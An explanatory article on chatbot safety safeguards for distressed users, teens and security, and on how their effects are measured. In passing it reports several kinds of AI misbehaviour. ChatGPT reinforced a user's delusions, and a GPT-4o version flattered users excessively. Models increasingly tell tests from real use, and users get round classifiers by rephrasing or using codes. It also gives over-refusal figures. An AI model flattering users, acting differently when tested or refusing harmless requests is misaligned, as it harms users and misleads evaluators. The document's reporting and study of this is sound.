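# Psychological, societal and security safeguards in AI products, and the evidence on their effects

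## What product safeguards are and how their effects are measured

A product safeguard is a feature, rule or trained behaviour that a company builds into an AI product to reduce harm to users, other people or security. Most of these products are chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, in which a language model (a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a conversation) replies to what a person types. Some safeguards are visible to users, such as a banner with a helpline number or a reminder to take a break, while others are not. Companies introduced most safeguards voluntarily, but legislators have started to require some. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) describes a California law on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or continuing emotional support. Since January 2026, the law has required operators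 of these chatbots to measure suicidal thinking by evidence-based methods and refer users who express it to crisis services.

It is fairly easy to show that a safeguard changes what a chatbot writes, but harder to show that it makes anyone better off. The reasons are much the same whether the safeguard concerns suicide, homework or weapons.

### The path of one request

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their week has been unbearable and asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. The question could come from a person in crisis, a parent who has just found an open packet, or a novelist. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) and its later post on users' wellbeing show where a company can intervene.

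The first safeguard is training, which happens long before a user sends a message. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for appropriate answers. The company decides what is appropriate based partly on people's feedback and partly on its own idea of Claude's character. The second safeguard is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Claude's system prompt includes guidance on sensitive subjects.

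A classifier is a model that runs alongside the conversation and estimates whether a message, an account or an image belongs to a given category, such as risk of self-harm. It can check what the user typed, what the chatbot is about to answer, or both. Anthropic runs several at once, each for one kind of harm. When a classifier flags something, the system can add instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. It can also change the interface. On Claude.ai, signs of suicidal thinking bring up a banner with helplines, even when the context is fiction.

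At the account level, Anthropic requires users to be 18 or over, warns those who break its rules and closes the accounts of the worst offenders. Monitoring software later summarizes individual exchanges and searches the summaries for patterns that no single message would reveal, such as an automated influence campaign.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science of general-purpose AI by more than 100 experts, calls this stacking of layers "defence-in-depth". One layer should catch what another misses, and there is some evidence that it does. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. Clinicians confirmed 80 conversations with suicidal or self-harm content that Ash's separate safety classifier had missed, but the model had offered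 crisis resources in 77 of them. In one understandable miss, a user had devised a private code of shapes and colours for degrees of risk, and the classifier did not react once the user wrote only in symbols.

Detecting harmful messages helps only if the product acts on what it detects. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) examined more than a million words of conversation in which, over nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged one man's belief that the fate of the world was in his hands. He found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the chatbot's messages.

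Safeguards also differ in whom they protect. Psychological safeguards, such as crisis banners, protect the person using the product. Societal safeguards, such as labels on AI-generated images, protect people who may never have used it, including voters, viewers and the person pictured. Security safeguards, such as classifiers that block help with malware or biological weapons, protect the targets of attack and crime. The same techniques can serve all three purposes, but the difficulties of measuring their effects differ. A company's records include its distressed users, but usually not the victims of a faked photograph or a scam. Attackers, unlike most people in distress, also try to defeat safeguards, and Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. A safeguard that worked against last year's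 attacks may therefore not work against new ones.

### Four levels of evidence

Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, proposed evaluating AI at three layers: the system's outputs, people's interactions with it, and its effects on society. A slightly finer division helps for product safeguards, because the same model can behave differently in testing and in a live product.

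1. **Behaviour in tests.** Developers send the model prepared messages and count how many replies meet their written standard for that kind of conversation. That share is the compliance rate.
2. **Behaviour in real traffic.** The same question, for conversations that real users started.
3. **What users then do.** They ring the helpline, close the app, carry on as before, or find another chatbot.
4. **The harm that follows.** Injuries, deaths, frauds, attacks, lost learning.

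Most published numbers measure the levels at the top of this list, while the public is mostly concerned about those at the bottom. An improvement at one level may not produce an improvement at the next, for several reasons.

Test scores depend heavily on how the test is designed. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 single messages about suicide or self-harm that involved clear risk, the model responded appropriately 98.6% of the time, compared with 86% in conversations of several turns. Anthropic ran these tests without the system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies, which is reasonable but means that the scores describe one layer of the product rather than the whole. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured (2026)* argues more generally that tests run through a programmers' interface can miss how the deployed system behaves, including whether its safety mechanisms hold. Bengio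 and colleagues call the result an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. They add that models have become better at telling a test from real use, which could hide dangerous behaviour from testers.

Even when a model behaves well in real use, the outcome depends on what the user does with its answer. The clearest measurement of this step comes from medicine, where Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, analysed a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues. Given complete case descriptions, language models named the right condition 95% of the time. Replacing the doctors' descriptions with patients' own wording lowered accuracy to 83%, and spreading the exchange over several turns lowered it to 64%. In the trial, where people talked to the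 models and reached their own conclusions, accuracy was 34%, no better than for people without a chatbot. A more realistic test could have revealed the first 31 points of the drop, but the last 30 depended on what people did, which no test of the model alone can observe. This split is rough, and Raman and colleagues do not expect the numbers to hold elsewhere. Crisis responses are a close parallel, because a chatbot can supply a helpline number every time without anyone calling it.

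A change in users' behavior does not necessarily reduce harm. Raman and colleagues cite another study, of health workers who tested patients for conditions such as malaria. The workers preferred the notes they wrote with a language model's help, but they got no better at directing tests to the patients who needed them. Effects on suicide are also hard to detect because suicide is rare. A 2025 review in *PLOS Medicine*, *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, gives a yearly rate of 0.01% in the general population. That is about 100 deaths a year among a million people, and chance alone would typically move the count by ten or so in either direction. A safeguard that prevented one death in ten would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance in a single year's figures, and a company would rarely learn of the deaths.

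For security safeguards, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety (2026)* argues for measuring "uplift", or how much more harm a person can do with a model than with conventional tools. Refusing a request does little to prevent harm if the person can easily find the same answer through a web search.

A safeguard also achieves less if the people it blocks move to another product. This is called displacement, and the first company would record it as a success even though the harm has only moved. Bengio and colleagues explain that displacement is hard to rule out because anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its internal parameters, and run it outside all monitoring. Its safeguards are easier to remove, and nobody can recall it. In early 2026 they estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. A ban from one service may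 therefore only delay a determined attacker and leave them with a somewhat worse model. A lonely teenager can switch to another companion app, perhaps one with fewer protections.

### Why rare dangers produce mostly false alarms

Many safeguards start with a classifier, so its errors limit how well the later steps can work. Recall is the share of dangerous cases that the classifier catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. When a flag appears, a company most needs to know the classifier's precision, which is the chance that the flag is right. Precision can't be calculated from the other two rates alone because it also depends on how common dangerous cases are.

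Write *p* for prevalence (the share of users who are truly at risk), *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate. Correct flags make up a share *p·r* of all users. The harmless users are a share 1 − *p*, and the classifier wrongly flags a fraction *f* of them. So:

precision = *p·r* / (*p·r* + (1 − *p*)·*f*)

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Among one million weekly users, that is 1,500 people. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate (both assumed for this example, not reported by OpenAI) would flag 1,350 of them and miss 150. It would also flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Its precision would be 1,350 out of 11,335, or about 12%, meaning that roughly seven of every eight flags would be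 wrong.

Better recall hardly raises the share of flags that are correct, which would be only 13% even if the classifier caught all 1,500. Lowering the false-positive rate helps far more, but the rate would have to drop to about 0.135% before half the flags were correct. The table holds recall at 90% and the population at one million, and varies the rest.

| Prevalence | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
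|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11.9% |
| 0.15% | 0.1% | 1,350 | 999 | 57.5% |
| 0.15% | 23% | 1,350 | 229,655 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 50% | 1% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |

Published results often resemble the bottom row, because researchers often test classifiers on balanced sets, half dangerous and half harmless, where almost any decent classifier looks precise. *SITO (2026)*, a test of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, warns that such precision is a poor guide to how many wrong flags a moderator will face, so it recalculates precision for prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%.

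Evidence is mixed on whether a 1% false-positive rate is realistic. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems (2026)* tested a screener that caught 90% of posts from a suicide forum but also flagged 23% of posts from forums on depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder, the figure used in the table. Some of those flags were probably right and the labels wrong, and the writers were far more troubled than the average chatbot user. Stamatis and colleagues found a false-positive rate below 1%. In a random sample of 600 Ash conversations, clinicians identified six with real risk. An AI judge, which the researchers used to search the conversations, flagged all six and five others, so its precision was 55%. But risk was present in 1% of those conversations, as one might expect in a mental-health app. At OpenAI's 0.15%, the same error rates would give a precision of about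 15%.

A classifier's error rate also depends on whether it is counted per message or per user. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 5% of users who send fifty harmless messages in a week at least once.

A precision of 12% can still be acceptable, depending on what the flag triggers. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes (2026)*, on defences against AI-assisted fraud, argues that the acceptable level depends on how burdensome the intervention is. More false alarms are tolerable if the response is a call back before a large transfer than if it is blocking routine calls. By the same reasoning, a helpline banner that seven in eight people did not need is a small nuisance, but an unneeded account lock or police visit is more serious. A correct flag can also lead to the wrong response. Krishnan and colleagues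 had a psychiatrist grade 516 posts from a suicide forum by severity and found that commercial moderation services separated low from high risk well but systematically over-predicted the most severe level. They argue that treating every such disclosure as an emergency exhausts crisis services and subjects people at lower risk to needless escalation.

A flag on a harmless user is a false positive. The related failure in a chatbot's answers is over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, as when the worried parent with the open packet gets a helpline number and no information. Safety scores that leave out over-refusal are easy to inflate, since a chatbot that refuses everything never says anything dangerous. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of benign requests on these topics. The trade-off is clearer in Ash, a therapy product.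 On one set of self-harm prompts, Ash gave harmful answers 0.4% of the time, against 12% for OpenAI's GPT-5. On another set, it directly answered only about 5% of the questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, while GPT-5 answered all of them. Such reticence may well be deliberate in a therapy product, but it would be a serious problem in a general assistant.

### How researchers study a safeguard

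The strongest design is the randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the safeguard. If some users are randomly assigned to see a break reminder, the groups are otherwise alike on average, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the reminder. Without random assignment, self-selection distorts the comparison. People who switch on a time limit have mostly already decided to cut down, so comparing them with everyone else attributes the effect of that decision to the feature. Even in a trial, volunteers may differ from ordinary users, and those who dislike the safeguard may drop out. A trial of a few thousand people over a few weeks will not capture a harm that affects one person in ten thousand a year, and a trial that records only what happens inside one app will miss what happens to users who move elsewhere.

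A before-and-after test compares the same measure before and after a launch. It is cheap to run, and often the only option once a company has changed the product for everybody. Its weakness is that it cannot separate the effects of changes that happen around the same time. For example, a company might retrain its model, add a helpline banner and move sensitive conversations to a different model within the same few weeks. The start of a school term or a burst of news coverage can also affect the results. Adding a comparison group that did not get the change, such as users in another country, reduces this uncertainty.

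Much of the testing of crisis responses relies on simulated users, which are language models that play a person in trouble. The ethical case for them is strong, since nobody should try out an unproven chatbot on someone who is suicidal. They can also be convincing. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior (2026)*, human raters judged only 1% of 488 simulated mental-health exchanges clearly artificial. But a conversation can seem plausible and still be unlike what users typically write. According to *VERA-MH (2026)*, which presents a test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, it is unclear what such conversations should resemble, because therapy transcripts, the clinicians' usual reference, do not show how people talk to chatbots.

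Direct comparisons suggest that simulated users are easier for an AI to serve than real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran a customer-service test with 451 real people in place of the simulated customers. The simulated customers were more cooperative, gave all their information at the start and seldom pushed back against mistakes, which inflated the AI's success rate. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) found that real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, while six of the seven simulators wrote between roughly 300 and 2,100. However, in *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that tests with simulated users underestimated performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were the poorest stand-ins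 for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Most of this evidence concerns shopping, bookings and everyday tasks. It seems unlikely that simulators are better at imitating someone who is frightened, vague or hostile, but that is an inference.

Company logs record real use, and only they have the scale to show rare events. But the company usually defines the harm, builds the classifier that counts it, writes the standard for a good reply and publishes the result. A fall in flagged conversations may mean that fewer people are in trouble, that the classifier now misses more of them, or that users have learned to phrase things differently. To state a misuse rate, a company also needs a count of all uses, and its count of harmful uses leaves out those it failed to detect. Outsiders can seldom check the results. Bengio and colleagues note that developers vary widely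 in how much they disclose about their safeguards, and that evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses remains limited.

The Ash audit shows how far careful work by insiders can go. Four of its six authors work for Slingshot AI. To guard against bias, they had clinicians review the random sample of 600 conversations blind, and in all six cases of real risk the chatbot had provided crisis resources. Zero failures in 600 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 0.5% of all conversations. Only about 1% of conversations involved any risk, so the chatbot could still be failing in up to half of those. The wider audit of 20,000 conversations found only three failures, which is much more reassuring, but it relied on the AI judge to find the cases.

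## ChatGPT's changes to how it answers people in distress

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. The update covered conversations that show signs of psychosis or mania, concern suicide or self-harm, or suggest emotional reliance, meaning attachment to a chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI published an unusually full set of before-and-after figures, which all show changes in the same direction but of considerably different sizes.

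### How the October 2025 update worked

OpenAI first wrote guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe what each kind of conversation looks like and which replies are good or bad. With delusions, for example, the model should take the person's fear seriously without agreeing that the belief is true. In one sample exchange, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT replies that no outside force can do that, offers a few exercises to calm the panic and suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend.

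More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care doctors contributed. Some wrote ideal answers to test messages, while others rated different models' replies or advised on the approach. OpenAI then retrained the model, using the guides to teach it and to score it before and after release.

Besides retraining the model, OpenAI changed ChatGPT to move sensitive conversations that began with other models to safer ones, offer crisis lines more widely and suggest breaks during long sessions. OpenAI attributes the later improvement on self-harm to both the new model and the additional safeguards, so its figures for real conversations don't isolate the effect of the retraining.

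### Why the measurements disagree

OpenAI measured the update in three ways. It estimated how often replies in real traffic fell short of its guides, and compared that rate with the rate for the default model of 15 August. It asked clinicians to compare the new model's replies with those of GPT-4o, the default until August 2025. It also had an automated grader score the new and previous versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind. The last row of the table is calculated from the row above it.

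| | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in non-compliant replies, real traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies against GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Compliance rate, automated grader | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |
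| Fall in failures implied by the grader | 89% | 61% | 94% |

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If the October rates still held, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million would be in each of the other groups, with some overlap. OpenAI warns that the estimates could change materially, because small differences in method matter a lot when the events are so rare.

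A rise in compliance is easy to confuse with a fall in failures. On psychosis and mania, compliance rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell from 73 to 8 in every 100 replies, a drop of 89%. Clinicians found a smaller fall there, of 39%, but the two figures don't contradict each other because the clinicians rated a different set of replies and compared them with a different model.

Still, the different baseline probably doesn't explain the whole gap. It seems likely that clinicians objected to some replies that the grader passed, or that the two sets of conversations differed greatly in difficulty. If the standard and difficulty had been the same, the new model's 8% failure rate, at 39% below GPT-4o's, would mean that GPT-4o failed about 13% of the time. The August version of GPT-5 failed 73% of the time, so replacing GPT-4o with it would have made failures more than five times as common. For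 emotional reliance, the same calculation gives GPT-4o a failure rate of about 5%, against 50% for its replacement. A rate that low is hard to believe for a model that many users became deeply attached to.

Clinicians also disagreed with each other about whether a reply was desirable, reaching the same verdict in 71–77% of cases. Two people guessing at random on a yes-or-no question would agree at least half the time, so this is at best about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A compliance rate of 97% therefore shows that the model closely follows OpenAI's guide, but it is weaker evidence that any given clinician would approve of its replies.

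OpenAI deliberately chose test conversations that were likely to draw bad replies, so that models would have room to improve, and it cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Hard conversations make the tests more sensitive, but selecting them this way could also exaggerate the new model's improvement. If OpenAI chose some of them because the older model had failed on them, almost any different model would do better on those. The traffic estimates avoid that problem, but OpenAI published only the percentage reduction, not the failure rates before and after. A 65% reduction could mean that failures fell from 20% of sensitive replies to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

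Some of the gains then shrank in the next default model, GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI ran it through related tests that *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* had introduced, in which a model checks replies for content that OpenAI's policies forbid. The pass rate on mental health had risen from 25% for the August model to 94% for the October model, but it fell to 88% for GPT-5.1 Instant, whose failure rate was about twice October's. The pass rate on emotional reliance fell from 99% to 95%. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a version that reasons at length before it answers, passed 68% of the mental-health tests. The October update had made no difference on one of the two self-harm tests, which concerns users' intent, as the August and October models both scored 89.3%.

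These figures do not measure what happened to users. OpenAI did not report whether more people called a helpline or spoke to a friend after the update, or whether users came to less harm.

### Remembering warning signs

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes safety summaries, a safeguard for cases where the risk in a question is clear only from an earlier conversation. For example, a person might tell ChatGPT on Monday that they want to die, then open a new conversation on Wednesday and ask how much of a painkiller is dangerous. Without the first conversation, the question looks like any other about medicine.

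A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about earlier warning signs. The system keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only when relevant to a serious concern about suicide, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT can then withhold a dangerous detail, try to calm the situation or steer the person towards something safer. OpenAI says it doesn't use the notes for general memory or personalization. Clinicians advised on when the system should write a note and how long the model should consider it.

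OpenAI also trained the model to notice risk that builds up within one long conversation, a problem that outside research had also identified. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), simulated users grew steadily more emotional while defending questionable behaviour. The chatbots generally stayed polite but became more likely to fail as the emotion escalated. The conversations were moral disputes more than suicidal crises, so the study supports OpenAI's premise only indirectly.

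In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant, the gains were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so it's hard to tell how good the results are. If the 50% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%.

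In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because a mistaken note can affect later conversations in which the user has said nothing alarming. OpenAI tested for side effects in everyday chats, and users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes. But people who once mentioned feeling low and later ask a harmless question about medicine are the most likely to get worse answers, and a test on everyday chats would include few of them. OpenAI has not said how often the system writes a note about someone who was never at risk.

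### Comparing older and newer models

GPT-4o was popular, although OpenAI had once had to withdraw a version of it for excessive flattery. When the company announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, thousands of users protested that the newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested that complaint. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten messages each, on subjects from panic attacks to a teenager looking for an AI friend. The researchers ran each conversation five times on each of three models, GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An automated judge scored each of the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

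Average empathy scores hardly differed across the models, ranging from 8.73 to 8.83. Crisis detection rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, while advice safety, which covers harmful advice and advice best left to professionals, fell from 9.70 to 9.28. The gaps were larger in individual scenarios. When a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis-detection score dropped to 3.6 in the second and third replies, whereas GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In the panic-attack conversation, advice safety fell from 9.68 with GPT-4o to 7.64 with GPT-5-mini. These results suggest that the newer model detects danger sooner but is more likely to give advice that it should leave to a doctor.

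The study is a weak check on OpenAI's claims. The first author's company makes the automated judge, and no human experts scored the replies for comparison. With five runs per model, neither of these two single-scenario gaps meets the study's stricter statistical threshold for comparing pairs of models. The study also compares whole generations of models, so it can't isolate the effect of the October update. Its most useful result may be the drop in scores for GPT-4o's early replies to the teenager, which the average for the whole conversation (6.76) largely hides.

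### What happens after the user says no

Most tests of crisis responses check whether a chatbot recommends help, but many people decline that help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which only a minority of people who saw a crisis line while searching online about suicide called it. People with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help.

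In September 2026, the researchers ran 150 scripted conversations with each of 17 chatbots. The simulated user opened by expressing a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide or an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended a person or service outside the conversation, the user declined, up to ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history for another ten messages, to see whether the chatbot would raise the matter again.

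Every conversation contained a referral, and 99.7% had one in the first reply, so a test of first replies alone would have shown almost no difference between the products. They differed sharply in how long they kept recommending help after the user refused it. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. Eight of the 17 chatbots dropped the referral after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations.

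The table gives Nepal and colleagues' results for six of them. The two middle columns cover replies to the refusals.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Replies that urged outside help | Replies that asked about safety | Referred again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.9% | 2.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7% | 89.5% | 97.4% | 78.7% |
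| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 82.6% | 97.0% | 82.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 43.1% | 98.4% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 19.2% | 83.5% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 2.6% | 100% | 76.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most persistent chatbot, repeating its referral almost every time, but it hardly ever asked whether the user was safe, so it was not clearly the best. Claude Opus 5.5 always asked, but it rarely mentioned outside help again until the subject changed. Chatbots that stopped repeating referrals sooner more often presented themselves as the user's source of support, which is worrying if the user has just said that the chatbot is the only one they can talk to.

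Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged outside help, only 2% asked about obstacles to getting it, such as cost, fear or a bad past experience. Suicide-prevention courses teach laypeople to ask about these obstacles, because a person may accept help once someone has dealt with the reason for refusing it.

In all five product lines where the researchers could compare two consecutive versions, the newer version dropped the referral after fewer refusals. For OpenAI's two lines, the average number of refusals it took fell by about half. Two of the five newer versions, including GPT-6 Sol, returned to the referral more often after the change of subject, and nobody has established how persistent a chatbot should be, so newer models are not necessarily worse overall. But as these results show, a company could improve its chatbot's score for first responses without noticing a change in another part of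 its crisis behaviour.

The simulated user had no age or history and refused in the same words ten times in a row, which few real people would do. The researchers also tested the models outside their apps and without a system prompt, so the results for "ChatGPT default model" don't reflect any instructions, banners or routing that OpenAI adds.

### Whether refusals and referrals can do harm

Some people object that these safeguards hurt the users they are supposed to protect. For example, someone with nobody else to talk to may describe their despair to a chatbot that had seemed warm, and get back a stock sentence and a telephone number. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call the result "abrupt refusal secondary harm". They argue that a sudden cut-off can feel like rejection, deepen isolation and discourage people from seeking help again.

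Ni and Yang support most of their case with argument. Therapists regard ending treatment without a transition as abandonment, and Ni and Yang reason that people who have formed an attachment to a chatbot may experience a refusal similarly. Their evidence is an anonymized social-media post from one distressed user and complaints that other researchers had collected, such as having to "fight with AI to get empathy". These reports show that some people feel hurt, but not how often it happens, how long the distress lasts or whether a gentler reply would have prevented it. Ni and Yang present their paper as a viewpoint that calls for such research.

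*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how models word their refusals by sending 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. Most models usually justified a refusal on ethical grounds, which puts the blame on the person asking, and softened it mainly by suggesting a safer alternative. But the requests covered 14 kinds of harm, many of them unrelated to mental health, and the study did not measure how people felt when they read the replies.

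One response to the objection is safe completion, in which the model gives the safe parts of an answer and leaves out the rest, rather than answering in full or refusing outright. A parent who asks about the painkiller could learn what to do if a child has swallowed some, without the chatbot stating a lethal dose. Yuan and colleagues (2025) favor this approach, arguing that it can meet a user's underlying need without giving harmful details, and OpenAI says its May 2026 work builds on it.

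Experiments suggest that people prefer replies that offer some help to bare refusals. Zheng and colleagues (2025), as reported by Li and colleagues, found that users viewed an unexplained refusal more negatively than a reply that gave safe general information and withheld the dangerous details. Wester and colleagues (2024) found that people rated brief denials as more frustrating and less useful than replies that informed or redirected them. Both experiments measured people's opinions of replies, not whether the replies made isolated people safer or more likely to seek help.

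Safe completion also addresses only half of the objection, because it works when someone asks for information that the model can divide into safe and unsafe parts. A person who writes that they don't want to be alive any more hasn't asked for such information, and the difficulty is recommending help without seeming to send them away. Ni and Yang suggest that the chatbot should acknowledge the person's feelings, explain its limits in plain language, offer at least two options and ask what would make reaching out easier. That question is very similar to the one about obstacles, which Nepal and colleagues found in only 2% of replies. Critics of abrupt referrals and critics of chatbots that give up too soon therefore agree on at least one change, though neither group has tested whether it helps.

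### Alerting someone the user has chosen

A user who is referred to help still has to make contact, when they may be least able to. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that can alert someone the user has chosen. An adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If the monitoring system later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start the conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the case, ideally within an hour. If they agree the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message that self-harm has come up, with advice on how to check in but no details of the chat.

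The human review should remove many of the false alarms that a classifier would produce on its own, but it adds some delay and means that a stranger reads a very private conversation. The feature is also a milder step than calling the police. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said that the company was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, to respect users' privacy.

OpenAI has not reported how many people have nominated a contact, how many alerts it has sent or what happened after those alerts. Such figures would be harder to interpret because people choose whether to use the feature, and the most isolated users may have nobody to nominate. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported in September that someone in crisis might find the feature hard to set up.

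### The lawsuits in California

Families who blame ChatGPT for a death or a breakdown have sued OpenAI. In February 2026, a San Francisco court joined 12 such cases into one coordinated proceeding. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the number of cases had grown to 33 by 1 December.

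The newest case concerns a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, six months after the October update and shortly before OpenAI announced safety summaries. His family alleges that he told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. If this is true, the October update did not prevent a very serious failure. Lawsuits cannot show how common such failures are, because they cover cases that ended badly and leave out people the safeguards may have helped. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgement, saying that initial filings often omit many of the circumstances.

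The court has not yet decided whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families reply that ChatGPT is a defective product because OpenAI designed it to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety.

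## ChatGPT for Teens and the outside test of its protections

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version of its chatbot for users aged 13 to 17. Seven weeks later, the American nonprofit Common Sense Media published a before-and-after test, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT. The test results were more mixed than the rating, and some of the worst failures predated the launch.

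### What OpenAI switched on

Teenagers use the same app and underlying model as adults, but OpenAI adds settings, instructions, classifiers and interface features for them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT turns on these additions when users give their age as 13 to 17 or when OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18.

Some protections apply without any action by parents. A setting called "Reduce sensitive content" limits material such as gore, dangerous viral challenges and extreme dieting, and the teenager can't switch it off. Under OpenAI's rules for conversations with under-18s, the model must not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence, imply that it has feelings, or engage in first-person sexual or violent role-play, even when it isn't graphic. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) mentions a ban on terms of endearment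 and a warning before teenagers upload images that may be private.

Other protections work only if a parent opens an account and links it to the teenager's. The teenager has to agree to the link and can undo it at any time. Once the accounts are linked, the parent can set Quiet Hours, during which the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and receive an alert when OpenAI's systems detect signs of suicide, self-harm or violence. Alerts about eating disorders, which OpenAI announced in August, went live on 10 September. In July, OpenAI also decided to tell linked parents when a teenager breaks its rules on violence, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*. Parents can't read the conversations.

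For schoolwork, Study Mode gives hints and questions instead of answers. A parent or teenager can schedule Study Hours, when new chats start in Study Mode. Teenagers who seem to want their homework done for them also get a reminder suggesting the mode.

### Crisis replies before and after the launch

Common Sense Media's research arm had already been testing ChatGPT on teen accounts that summer. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers posing as teenagers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half between 13 July and 17 August and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. They used the same prompts, kinds of accounts and plan in both periods.

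The most important part was a set of 390 messages about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a referral to a specific kind of professional or a pointer to general medical help. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those 201 messages on accounts with a stated age of 13.

| Share of replies that | Before launch | After launch |
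|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Gave at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Suggested a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Ended on a question | 28% | 2% |

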